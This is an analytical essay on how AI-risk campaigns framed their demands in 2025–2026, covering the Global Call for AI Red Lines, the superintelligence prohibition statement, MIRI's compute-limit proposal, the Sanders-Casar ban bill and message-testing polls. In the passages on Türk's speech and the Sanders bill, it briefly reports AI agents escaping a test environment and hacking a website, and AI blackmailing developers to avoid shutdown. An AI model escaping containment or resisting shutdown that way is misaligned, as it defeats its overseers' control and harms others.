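Segerie's account deserves some weight because he helped to recruit the signatories and presumably heard their objections. But he was defending his own decision to readers who disliked it, and his account isn't a test of the word's effect. By "prevented" he could mean that people refused to sign a draft containing the word, or only that the organisers expected them to refuse. The heads of state who signed were all former ones, who don't need a government's permission.

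However, at least one of the former heads of state who signed the call had already accepted similar language. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was chair of The Elders in February 2024, when that group of former leaders published a letter with the Future of Life Institute that treated ungoverned AI as one of several existential threats. "Existential threat" is vaguer than "extinction", though, and a leader may accept it more readily in a letter that is also about climate change and nuclear weapons.

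The organisers could have tested the claim by choosing at random which invitees saw the word. If the word deterred most of the people who would otherwise have signed, the effect would be easy to detect. For example, if 40 percent would sign without it and 20 percent with it, two groups of 100 would show a statistically significant difference nearly nine times in ten. However, former presidents talk to one another, and some would have noticed that they had received different texts.

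The call did attract people beyond AI researchers. Its press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports support from 70 organisations and more than 200 individuals, including nine former heads of state or ministers and ten Nobel laureates. But policy groups organised the call and launched it at the UN, so they would probably have reached more politicians than the Center for AI Safety did in 2023, whatever wording they used.

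### Replies from people who missed the word

Several readers on LessWrong agreed with Segerie. One with experience of regulation wrote that officials either know too little about extinction risk to commit to anything, or know enough to see that experts disagree about probabilities and timelines, and so become more sceptical. Another preferred to say "disempowerment risk" to laypeople. This reader thought "extinction" distracts from the important step, losing control, and emphasizes what happens afterwards, which is more speculative and invites complaints about science fiction.

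One reader joked that a superintelligence turning the whole planet into paperclips would certainly be a national security concern and a systematic human rights violation. The organisers had dropped the word "extinction", but the same reader noticed that some of the suggested red lines, such as those on self-replication and on systems that people can't shut down, only make sense if the danger is the AI itself.

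The most serious criticism was about another omission, superintelligence itself. One reader thought this would be the most important red line, because narrower bans might not restrain a system that surpassed people the way people surpass animals, and worried that leaving it out would make the subject seem less serious. The reply was that the suggested red line on self-improvement would stop AI before it reached superintelligence.

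But the reader pointed out that AI companies already used AI to write code and help with research, so the line would have to separate permissible help from forbidden self-improvement. Requiring a human to approve each step might achieve little if the human approved everything. The reader suggested drawing the line at a level of measured ability in long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. The exchange shows that people can call for a "red line" on self-improvement before agreeing on where to draw it. They may have very different limits in mind, and the difference would matter most for companies that have already automated much of their research.

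The organisers don't seem to have lost many supporters who fear extinction by leaving the word out. Dan Hendrycks, who organised the 2023 extinction statement, signed the call, and so did Hinton, Bengio and PauseAI. They had little reason to refuse, since they could still mention extinction elsewhere. Russell did so in the launch press release, where he said that advanced AI could be the most significant event in human history and that world powers must "ensure it is not the last". The omission may have hurt public understanding of the call, but nobody has measured that.

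### A broad coalition without a fixed list

By 2026 more than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations had signed the call. They include the head of Reporters Without Borders, the economist Joseph Stiglitz, Peace Movement Aotearoa, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and the Chinese AI company Z.ai. They probably don't agree on which AI systems should be illegal, and the call doesn't require them to.

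The campaign suggests ten examples of red lines on its website but says it "does not focus on endorsing any specific red lines", leaving the definitions to scientists and diplomats. Six examples are about uses, including launching nuclear weapons, mass surveillance and impersonating humans. The other four, about what AI systems can do, cover cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with weapons of mass destruction, self-replication or self-improvement without human authorisation, and systems that people can't shut down immediately after losing control.

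The strategic ambiguity of "red lines" lets people with different concerns sign the same call. A children's charity can sign because of the example about abusive images, and a scientist who fears extinction because of the one about self-replication. One LessWrong reader liked the phrase, arguing that leaving the limits open respects the autonomy of the people who negotiate them, while "ban AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches humans across most tasks) could sound like an order to stop talking and obey.

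The wording also leaves open whether each limit would stop a company from building a system or only from releasing it. The example on weapons of mass destruction prohibits "deployment", so a company could apparently build a model with knowledge of such weapons and keep it in the laboratory. The example on self-replication prohibits both development and deployment. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, supported red lines in a speech covered by Communications of the ACM and said that "certain systems should not be built or deployed". Some signatories who work at AI companies may accept a ban on deploying such systems more easily than a ban on building them.

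Journalists noticed the vagueness immediately. A news report reposted as Creative Collaboration's *‘AI red lines’ campaign launches at U.N* (2025) called the General Assembly "the perfect place for a very nonspecific declaration". (It also listed Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the organisations that signed. The campaign's own list has individual employees of both companies but neither company.)

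Other reports gave the demand different meanings. The Standard's *Scientists urge global AI red lines as leaders gather at UN* defined red lines as internationally agreed bans on uses "deemed too risky under any circumstances". This was close to the organisers' definition but left out limits on what systems can do. The headline of Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) replaced the prohibitions with a consensus, which a government could join without banning anything. The headline of HOLO's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025) blamed companies, although the call doesn't use that language. Segerie counted 250 mentions and articles in the mass media, but they may have left readers with different ideas of what the campaign wanted.

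He had explained the aim more clearly at the launch. HOLO quoted him as saying that countries still divided over how to use AI should at least "agree on what AI must never do". This implies that red lines are the easiest part of AI policy, which is plausible for launching nuclear weapons but much less so for autonomous weapons or surveillance, which some governments value highly. All 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against mass surveillance and social scoring in 2021, and the campaign counts it as an existing red line. But the recommendation isn't binding and sets no penalty, so a government can endorse it and continue mass surveillance.

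No published survey seems to have tested the phrase "red lines" against "ban", "limits" or "safeguards" while keeping the policy the same. The campaign says research institutes, think tanks and independent organisations support red lines more widely than any other measure. Those organisations follow AI policy, and the claim concerns the idea more than the words. A useful experiment would name one prohibition, such as a ban on AI that copies itself without permission, and vary only whether it is called a "red line". Without a named prohibition, researchers would mostly learn whether people support limits on unspecified dangers, and nearly everyone probably does.

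### The deadline at the end of 2026

The call was for an enforceable agreement by the end of 2026, but the campaign's own plan would at most have led to treaty negotiations by then. Under that plan, governments might endorse initial red lines at the AI summit in India in February and define them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, they would either begin a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or issue a joint statement launching them.

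Most of these steps didn't happen as planned. The campaign's progress summary mentions a workshop during the Indian summit but no endorsement by governments. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the Geneva dialogue ended with a call for an "inclusive, beneficial, and collaborative" system of AI governance, but doesn't mention red lines.

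The campaign was more successful at getting people to meet. It held six workshops in five countries and worked with diplomats from more than 20. It reports that the same six areas of risk came up independently in every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. All six are also among the examples on the campaign's website. The organisers chose whom to invite, and many participants had presumably read the call, so the agreement between workshops is weak evidence that governments are converging.

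The UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, adopted the phrase in a speech to the Human Rights Council on 7 September 2026, published as *HRC63* (Türk, 2026). He asked countries that host AI companies or belong to their supply chains to "come together around agreed red lines". He also said he shared the concern that advanced AI could pose "an existential risk to humanity". A year earlier, the organisers had thought it wise to keep these two ideas separate.

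This doesn't prove the organisers wrong, because Türk was speaking for himself and didn't need 200 co-signatories. He was also speaking after an incident in July, when AI agents built by OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Türk said that AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off, is "too powerful". That is more specific than anything in the text of the call and comes close to defining a red line, though nobody had agreed beforehand what should happen to a company whose system crossed it.

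Governments mostly avoided the term "red lines". On 22 September, exactly a year after the launch, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models before release. They suggested that a new international body could bring states together when AI passes "agreed-upon thresholds" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Such a threshold can serve partly as a red line, but the expected response to crossing it is a meeting rather than a prohibition. The signatories included Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

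The campaign also claims that Chinese premier Li Qiang, US vice president JD Vance and Pope Francis, among others, have supported binding international guardrails since the launch, although Francis died five months before it. "Guardrails" is also a weaker term than "red lines", because it implies keeping an activity within limits rather than prohibiting it.

The United States objected to any international control of AI as well as to the wording, so a milder phrase is unlikely to satisfy it. On the same day as the 21-country statement, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as quoted in Borenstein's *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). At the Security Council a day later, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that international dialogue must not "drift toward global governance",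 according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The United States and China still made a narrow deal on AI incidents that month, so they could cooperate on AI risks without a shared list of prohibitions.

By late November 2026, governments had still not reached the agreement that the call demanded, and the UN was planning for a later date. At the end of a summit in Barbados on 23 November, Secretary-General António Guterres called on states to begin discussing a framework for managing AI risks, as allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports. He wanted it within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). The next day he asked the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls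 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) paraphrased his request.

Some campaigners had always wanted a stronger demand. The moratorium in the headline of Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* is a halt on all frontier AI, which is far broader than a ban on particular abilities. Some civil society groups are evidently willing to sign blunter texts than the Global Call.

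### Companies that draw their own lines

The call is for governments to build on existing law and "voluntary corporate commitments". At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies had pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework of this kind, and the campaign describes these as red lines already in operation. Under OpenAI's framework, for example, if a model passes a critical level of hacking ability, the company will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

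A company that sets such a limit for itself also decides whether it has crossed the limit and how to respond. The organisers acknowledged in their launch post that nothing prevents companies from setting thresholds too high or not setting any. Companies have continued to favour voluntary limits. In September 2026 executives signed a "morally binding" accord to "self-police", according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026).

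Anthropic's dispute with the US military in early 2026 fits the diplomatic metaphor better, because the company was setting limits for someone else. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, had a $200 million contract that barred it from using Anthropic's AI for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States, and it wanted the company to drop both restrictions. Anthropic refused, and more than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own companies to uphold the same limits. Both subjects are on the Global Call's list of examples.

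Many reporters called the two restrictions Anthropic's "red lines", and OpenAI used the phrase for the limits in its own agreement with the department. The phrase came to cover private contract terms as well as the international prohibitions that campaigners want. This broader use may help campaigners by making limits on AI sound normal, or hurt them by suggesting that companies are already taking care of the problem.

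The contract set a clear boundary, the party that might cross it was known, and Anthropic could respond by withholding its product. But the government had more power than its supplier. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, which penalized the company that had set the boundary.

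## “Ban superintelligence”: from an open letter to a bill, 2025 to 2026

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, left governments to decide what to prohibit. A month later, on 22 October, the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, an open letter consisting of one sentence and a short preamble. Its signatories "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably".

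The institute had asked for a pause in 2023. The change to "prohibition" shifts the burden of proof, because a prohibition stays until somebody makes the case for lifting it. The wording is also stricter than it looks, because "not lifted before" makes both consensus and buy-in necessary for lifting the prohibition without guaranteeing that they will be enough.

The text gives no way to measure either condition. Public buy-in could mean approval in a referendum, a legislature or a poll. This is an unusual requirement for a dangerous technology, because it would let the public refuse a superintelligence that every scientist considered safe. People who object to superintelligence for religious or economic reasons therefore have a reason to sign.

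The preamble's list of concerns starts with people becoming economically obsolete and disempowered, continues with losses of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, then national security, and ends with "even potential human extinction". Someone who worries mainly about work can therefore sign without feeling that they have endorsed a prediction of extinction. Mentioning extinction last was a compromise between the 2023 extinction statement, which made the word central, and the Global Call, which left it out.

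Mary Robinson signed both the Global Call and the new statement, so the word didn't put off every former head of state. But a word is easier to accept in a preamble than in the demand.

### A target that spares existing AI

The preamble begins by praising "innovative AI tools" for their potential to bring health and prosperity, then distinguishes them from superintelligence. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), which the institute's website now dates to the following March, presents the signatories as wanting controllable tools for health, energy and education "rather than slowing down AI development". The institute's own 2023 letter had asked for such a slowdown.

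This contrast lets signatories support technology. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, wanted to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools" that cure diseases, but called superintelligent machines immoral and "completely unnecessary". The actor Stephen Fry also said there was no need for them. Had the letter opposed AI in general, signatories who still used chatbots would have had to explain why.

AI companies had also publicly said they wanted to build superintelligence. Meta had named a division Superintelligence Labs a few months earlier, and Sam Altman had written that OpenAI was turning its attention to superintelligence. Opponents of the campaign against killer robots could say that nobody intended to build a Terminator, but an AI company can't so easily dismiss superintelligence as imaginary while raising money to create it.

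But companies use the word because it sounds like an achievement. President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He added that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", and a listener who believes that will see a ban on superintelligence as a plan to lose.

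### Who signed and who held back

The first signatories included Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The institute also recruited the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, Prince Harry and Meghan, and five Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety called them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

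The letter passed 32,000 signatures early on, about as many as the 2023 letter has collected in total, and later passed 50,000. It is hard to judge the effect of the wording from these totals, because the second letter had more celebrity signatories and came after two and a half more years of AI progress. The signatories' political range is more informative. Bannon and Rice would presumably disagree about how to regulate AI companies, but they didn't have to agree on that to sign the statement.

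Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei had all signed the extinction statement, but none of them signed this one. It called for a ban on technology that two of their companies had set out to build and the third expected to be possible soon. Some employees did sign, as did Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who recalled people at the company saying that they had to "sell the public on AGI" or the public wouldn't let them build it.

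Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, explained in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* why he signed both the extinction statement and the new one but not the 2023 pause letter, which he had thought deeply flawed. He now thinks the pause letter did harm, because opponents have spent years using it "as a club" against people who warn about advanced AI, most of whom never wanted a pause at that time. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, signed the new statement although he would have written a different one.

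### The poll released with the statement

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) describes a survey of 2,000 American adults, conducted between 29 September and 5 October. Respondents read brief descriptions of "expert-level AI" and "superhuman AI" and gave their views on developing each. The options quoted in the institute's full report (2025) included that it should "never be developed", or be developed "only after confirming it can be controlled and made safe", "through normal business processes" or "as quickly as possible".

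Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent of respondents chose "never" for superhuman AI and another 34 percent wanted confirmation of safety first. (The institute donates to Transformer's publisher.) The institute publicised the sum, 64 percent, as support for its position. Nearly half of those people had rejected superhuman AI unconditionally. They could still support the statement as a minimum, but they might be unhappy with a law that allowed superintelligence once scientists approved.

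Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", but the poll supports a weaker claim. Only 5 percent wanted development as quickly as possible, and Tegmark counted everyone else as opposed to a race, including people who would leave the matter to normal business and people with no clear view. That last group could be large. On expert-level AI, 57 percent chose one of the two restrictive answers and just under 10 percent chose one of the two permissive ones, so about a third chose neither kind.

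The poll also does not test the campaign's vocabulary. It used "superhuman AI", which is easier to understand than "superintelligence", and respondents had just read what it meant. None of the four answers contains "ban" or "prohibition". In a separate question, 64 percent supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The two questions had different targets and the same people answered both, so the matching figures do not show that a pause and a prohibition are equally popular.

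Of the reasons against advanced AI, respondents rated extinction, human enfeeblement and the concentration of power highest. The preamble had listed extinction last, perhaps because it was written for signatories and not for the public.

### A ban, a moratorium or a pause

Supporters of the statement didn't agree on what to call its demand. In the launch press release, Tegmark said experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Russell saw it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. Fortune (2025) and the Center for AI Safety called it a moratorium, and Transformer called it a ban in its headline.

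Russell's reading is defensible. A new drug is illegal to sell until a regulator approves it, and people don't call this a ban on medicine. But drug companies know which trials they must run, while no one yet knows how to show that a superintelligence is safe. One reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met both of the statement's conditions, and suspected that they were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever. Critics could therefore attack the same sentence as either a disguised pause or a disguised permanent ban.

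Dean Ball, who had recently left a post as a White House adviser on AI, objected to the conditions. He said he would have stayed silent if the statement had been "we shouldn't do this ever". He worried about "until proven safe" because he couldn't see how existing research would continue while everyone waited for the proof. This surprised Kokotajlo, who imagined the drafters had added the conditions to win over people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspected that Ball would also have objected to an unconditional version, on different grounds.

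Ball also argued that any concrete version of the policy "would not feel nice to sign". He expected somebody to build superintelligence soon after it became possible unless there was worldwide coordination to prevent it. But he thought such coordination would give some global body nearly unchecked power, which he considered worse. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, agreed and called the text a "Stop AI" letter, although it was written to exempt most AI.

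Mowshowitz replied that these aren't the only two choices, and that if they were, building superintelligence at the first opportunity would not be a nice policy to sign either. He read the demand narrowly, to mean that under anything like present conditions, developers shouldn't be allowed to take an action that has a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. Krishnan didn't expect even human-level AI soon, and Mowshowitz pointed out that if this forecast was right, a reasonable version of the prohibition would barely affect AI development for years.

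Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, defended the lack of detail. He argued that a vague statement can establish that many people share a goal, and the plans can come afterwards. The Center for AI Safety made the same "common knowledge" argument for its one-sentence statement in 2023.

### Where superintelligence begins

A harder problem is how to define superintelligence. The preamble describes AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", while the press release for the same statement requires it to outperform all humans only at "most" such tasks. A system that surpassed every scientist and programmer but was a mediocre novelist and negotiator might meet the press release's definition but not the preamble's. Neither definition includes a test, and a developer may not know that a system qualifies until after training it.

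Tegmark answered that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball thought restrictions on child labour were far easier to implement. Tegmark's analogy holds for the order of events, since laws often follow slogans, and legislators did eventually settle on an age. But age is easy to measure, whereas abilities differ from task to task, so it is harder to agree on a threshold for superintelligence. A mistake is also more serious if one system on the wrong side of the threshold could be catastrophic.

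Some people also hear "superintelligence" as science fiction. The virologist Angela Rasmussen, responding to the later American bill, wrote that at some point "we should ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". Another of Mowshowitz's readers thought the public was worn out by twenty years of warnings that the world was about to end. The institute's poll offers some evidence that the public doesn't see superintelligence as science fiction, because 49 percent of respondents expected superhuman AI within five years. But respondents had just read an explanation of the term, so the poll doesn't show what people imagine when they hear the word by itself.

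### What a prohibition would contain

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley nonprofit that Soares leads, has set out the details that the statement omitted. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict what developers need to build superintelligence, so nobody would have to determine whether a system is superintelligent.

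One restriction limits the total number of calculations developers can use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but not for smaller ones. Inspectors could check compliance because large training runs require thousands of specialised chips. The coalition would track the chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

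Limits on computing alone wouldn't be enough, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. The agreement would therefore also prohibit some research on AI algorithms, much as governments restrict research on nuclear and chemical weapons. People could keep using existing AI.

This version is much broader than the one Mowshowitz described. Scher and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, four times the proposed limit. Developers would have to stop well short of superintelligence, and the halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities. They concede that the agreement would give up beneficial AI, end the American lead and create some risk of authoritarian abuse, though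 they think that risk is smaller than under the present course.

Their proposal partly supports both sides of the 2025 argument. The prohibition can have a measurable threshold, as Tegmark implied, but, as Ball feared, existing research could not continue unchanged under it. Other versions might be milder, so a person who signed the statement to keep AI tools and stop superintelligence would still need to know which version was being proposed.

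### “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky had published the bluntest case for a ban in September 2025. The title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, clearly implies the demand without stating it. "Anyone" includes careful companies as well as reckless ones, and America as well as China, so the title also counters the argument that the right side has to win the race. The title calls the technology only "it", but half of the title states the harm, which the word "superintelligence" does not convey.

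The title also leaves out a qualification. According to Scher and colleagues, the book's claim is about superintelligence built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and present understanding. Supporting a ban also doesn't require the certainty that the title expresses. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be unacceptable and justify a halt, so someone who puts the chance at 10 percent might well support the ban while rejecting the title.

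In March 2026, Soares presented the book's argument at Harvard. He spoke for about 13 minutes, then Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and 89 of the roughly 180 people present answered both surveys. Respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

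The median answer moved from the 40–60 percent band to the 60–80 percent band. Because the bands are wide, a small change in answers can move the median this far. The average, calculated from the midpoint of each band, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Fifty-four people stayed in the same band, 29 moved up and 6 moved down. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 extinction statement rose from 73 to 85 percent.

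Estimates rose most among people new to the arguments. Of the 15 who had previously heard only a little about them, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, and the group's average rose by 12 points. The average rose by 3 points among the 32 who had heard a great deal. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but the group is too small to draw a conclusion from.

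The audience was also far from typical. Its members had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with that title, and nearly half said they already knew a great deal about the subject or were experts. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer to a similar question that did not assume companies would be unimpeded was 5 percent. The study had no control group that attended a different talk, so some of the change could have come from answering the same questions twice or from wanting to please the speaker, who co-wrote the study.

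Even if the event caused the whole change, the audience heard an hour of argument rather than a slogan. Someone who only sees the title in a shop window gets neither the reasons nor the answers to objections. Even after that hour, the average listener still thought there was a substantial chance that someone could build superintelligence without everyone dying.

### The Sanders and Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The bill combines the two demands the Future of Life Institute had made separately: a prohibition on superintelligence and a pause on the most advanced AI.

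The ban is permanent. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, defined superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or can easily be modified to do so. This definition is far broader than AI that outperforms all humans at essentially everything, and it could plausibly cover systems already on sale. The later full text raised the threshold to beating human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026).

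A system also counts as superintelligence if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. This part of the definition is about harm rather than intelligence, so it gives "superintelligence" a threatening meaning that the word lacks in ordinary speech.

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, ten times MIRI's limit. It would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

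The ban and the pause each address a weakness in the other. A ban on superintelligence alone would do little at first, because no agency could tell how close a company was to building it. The pause would keep the leading companies where they are while the government created a department that could. Once the pause ended, though, the new department might approve ever more powerful systems until one of them was superintelligent. The ban sets a limit that the department couldn't waive. The pause could also last much longer than its supporters suggest, if a later Congress refused to fund the department whose rules would end it.

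Unlike the October statement, the bill sets no conditions for lifting its ban, and it lost at least one potential ally as a result. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has called for an AI agency for years and was open to a pause, even a long one. But in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he opposed a "permanent, unilateral ban" as too broad, naive about the difficulty of benchmarking AI, and certain to leave the United States behind. He preferred wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute that would let developers build more powerful general systems once they had shown an independent authority that these were under control. No wording would have satisfied both Marcus and Ball, who had objected to a conditional prohibition and said he could have tolerated an unconditional one.

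Sanders's post announcing the bill led with a call for an "immediate global PAUSE on advanced AI development", and Marcus had no objection to it. The bill's title leads with the ban instead. Marcus was judging two different policies, so his reaction isn't evidence that "pause" is a better word for the same thing.

In Entman's terms, the October statement proposed a remedy but named no culprit, whereas the bill's sponsors named one. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the senator's office blames "AI oligarchs" and describes recent cases of AI systems escaping their developers' control. It also quotes promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to halt or pause work if a model outpaced their safeguards, and presents the bill as holding the companies to those promises. The October statement had also borrowed from the companies, using their term for their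 goal, "superintelligence".

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, Google DeepMind engineer Swante Scholz, said an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, gave the sponsors credit but wanted "a more measured approach". The report described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican Congress. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) interpreted the proposal as a sign that Sanders saw an audience for much more aggressive policy. Pollsters soon began asking the public about the proposal.

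Opponents described a much broader ban. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, responded to the announcement by warning against "banning advances in artificial intelligence". A widely viewed post on X announced that all AI development in the United States would be paused. Casar replied to such fears by saying the bill would not pause all AI systems, and spoke of the medical breakthroughs the technology might bring.

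The bill's text made that distinction harder to defend. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, points out that the bill also outlaws any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Any one of six traits is enough, including the ability to deceive humans, to help design weapons of mass destruction, or to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models can already automate research to build smarter AI and get around restrictions to hack into computers, so by their own account they had proposed to ban existing systems permanently.

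It makes sense for the precursor clause to stop developers early, as MIRI's proposal also does, because it may be too late to prohibit a system once it is clearly superintelligent. But the clause loses much of the name's broad appeal. "Superintelligence" attracted people as different as Bannon and Rice because it meant something that didn't exist yet and that they could do without, while the clause would cover products that people use at work.

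In November Casar narrowed the target, posting "Ban RSI", short for recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He suggested a "skinny bill" on this alone, which he thought might attract Republicans. Few voters would recognise the abbreviation, and those who did might think it meant repetitive strain injury. Companies are already beginning to pursue recursive self-improvement, though, so opponents can't dismiss it as hypothetical. But according to Reason, the September bill used the term only once and never defined it, and a skinny bill would have to specify how much of the work AI may do in building a new model.

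## Extinction messages tested against jobs, children and real incidents, 2025 to 2026

A title such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* helps a campaign only if the warning leads people to act. In November 2025, two months after the book came out, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* argued that most people won't act on such a warning. Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and his three co-authors advise campaigners to start with jobs and children instead.

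In April, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) cited research by Seismic, a foundation it describes as a group of marketing veterans who now focus on AI safety. The article was about safety advocates who had turned to making social media videos. For the previous decade, wealthy donors had mostly paid for efforts to convince elite institutions that AI could be an existential risk. An argument that convinced officials and academics might not hold the attention of someone scrolling through videos.

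### Seismic's eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, Seismic surveyed 1,063 Americans online to find out which messages would lead people to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. It tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was most compelling and which was least.

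In Seismic's test, messages about jobs were the most compelling, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last, below inequality and mental health. The bottom three themes scored below zero, which means that people picked those messages as the least compelling more often than as the most compelling. Each message appeared about 3,500 times, so the large gaps between themes are unlikely to be due to chance.

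Each theme had only three messages, though, so one unpopular message can lower a theme's average considerably. This happened to mental health, where people strongly disliked a message about an AI therapist that left its user doubting what was real. The other two mental health messages averaged about zero. The messages about children did well more consistently.

Age and politics made some difference. Existential risk came fourth of the six themes among people aged 18 to 24. Those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and those aged 35 to 44 paid more attention to mental health. Respondents aged 65 and over with adult children reacted most strongly to jobs and children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk did worst "across all demographics",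 but their detailed results support the slightly weaker claim that it came last or second-last in most groups.

### What the scores leave out

Suppose 100 people each see the same four messages once and choose the most and least compelling. A message's score is the share of people who chose it as the most compelling minus the share who chose it as the least.

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
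|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 50 | 10 | +0.40 |
| Children | 30 | 10 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 10 | 20 | −0.10 |
| Extinction | 10 | 60 | −0.50 |

Each respondent gives one plus and one minus, so the scores add up to zero and at least one message has to score below zero, however persuasive all four are. The table would look the same if none of them persuaded anyone. If the messages about jobs and children were replaced with complaints about dull chatbot prose and ugly AI pictures, extinction might come first without any change in its wording or its effect on readers.

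The table also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Ten people found extinction the most compelling message. If those ten would join a march and the fifty who chose jobs would stay at home, the message with the lowest score would recruit the most marchers. A protest group needs a committed minority more than mild agreement from everyone else, so Seismic's ranking is less useful to PauseAI than to a campaign that needs a majority of voters.

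Other surveys also show that the top concern depends on which concerns people are asked about. The research and education website Clearer Thinking asked people to rate 16 concerns about AI. They rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control well above the rest, and none of these was among Seismic's six themes.

### Why extinction might put people off

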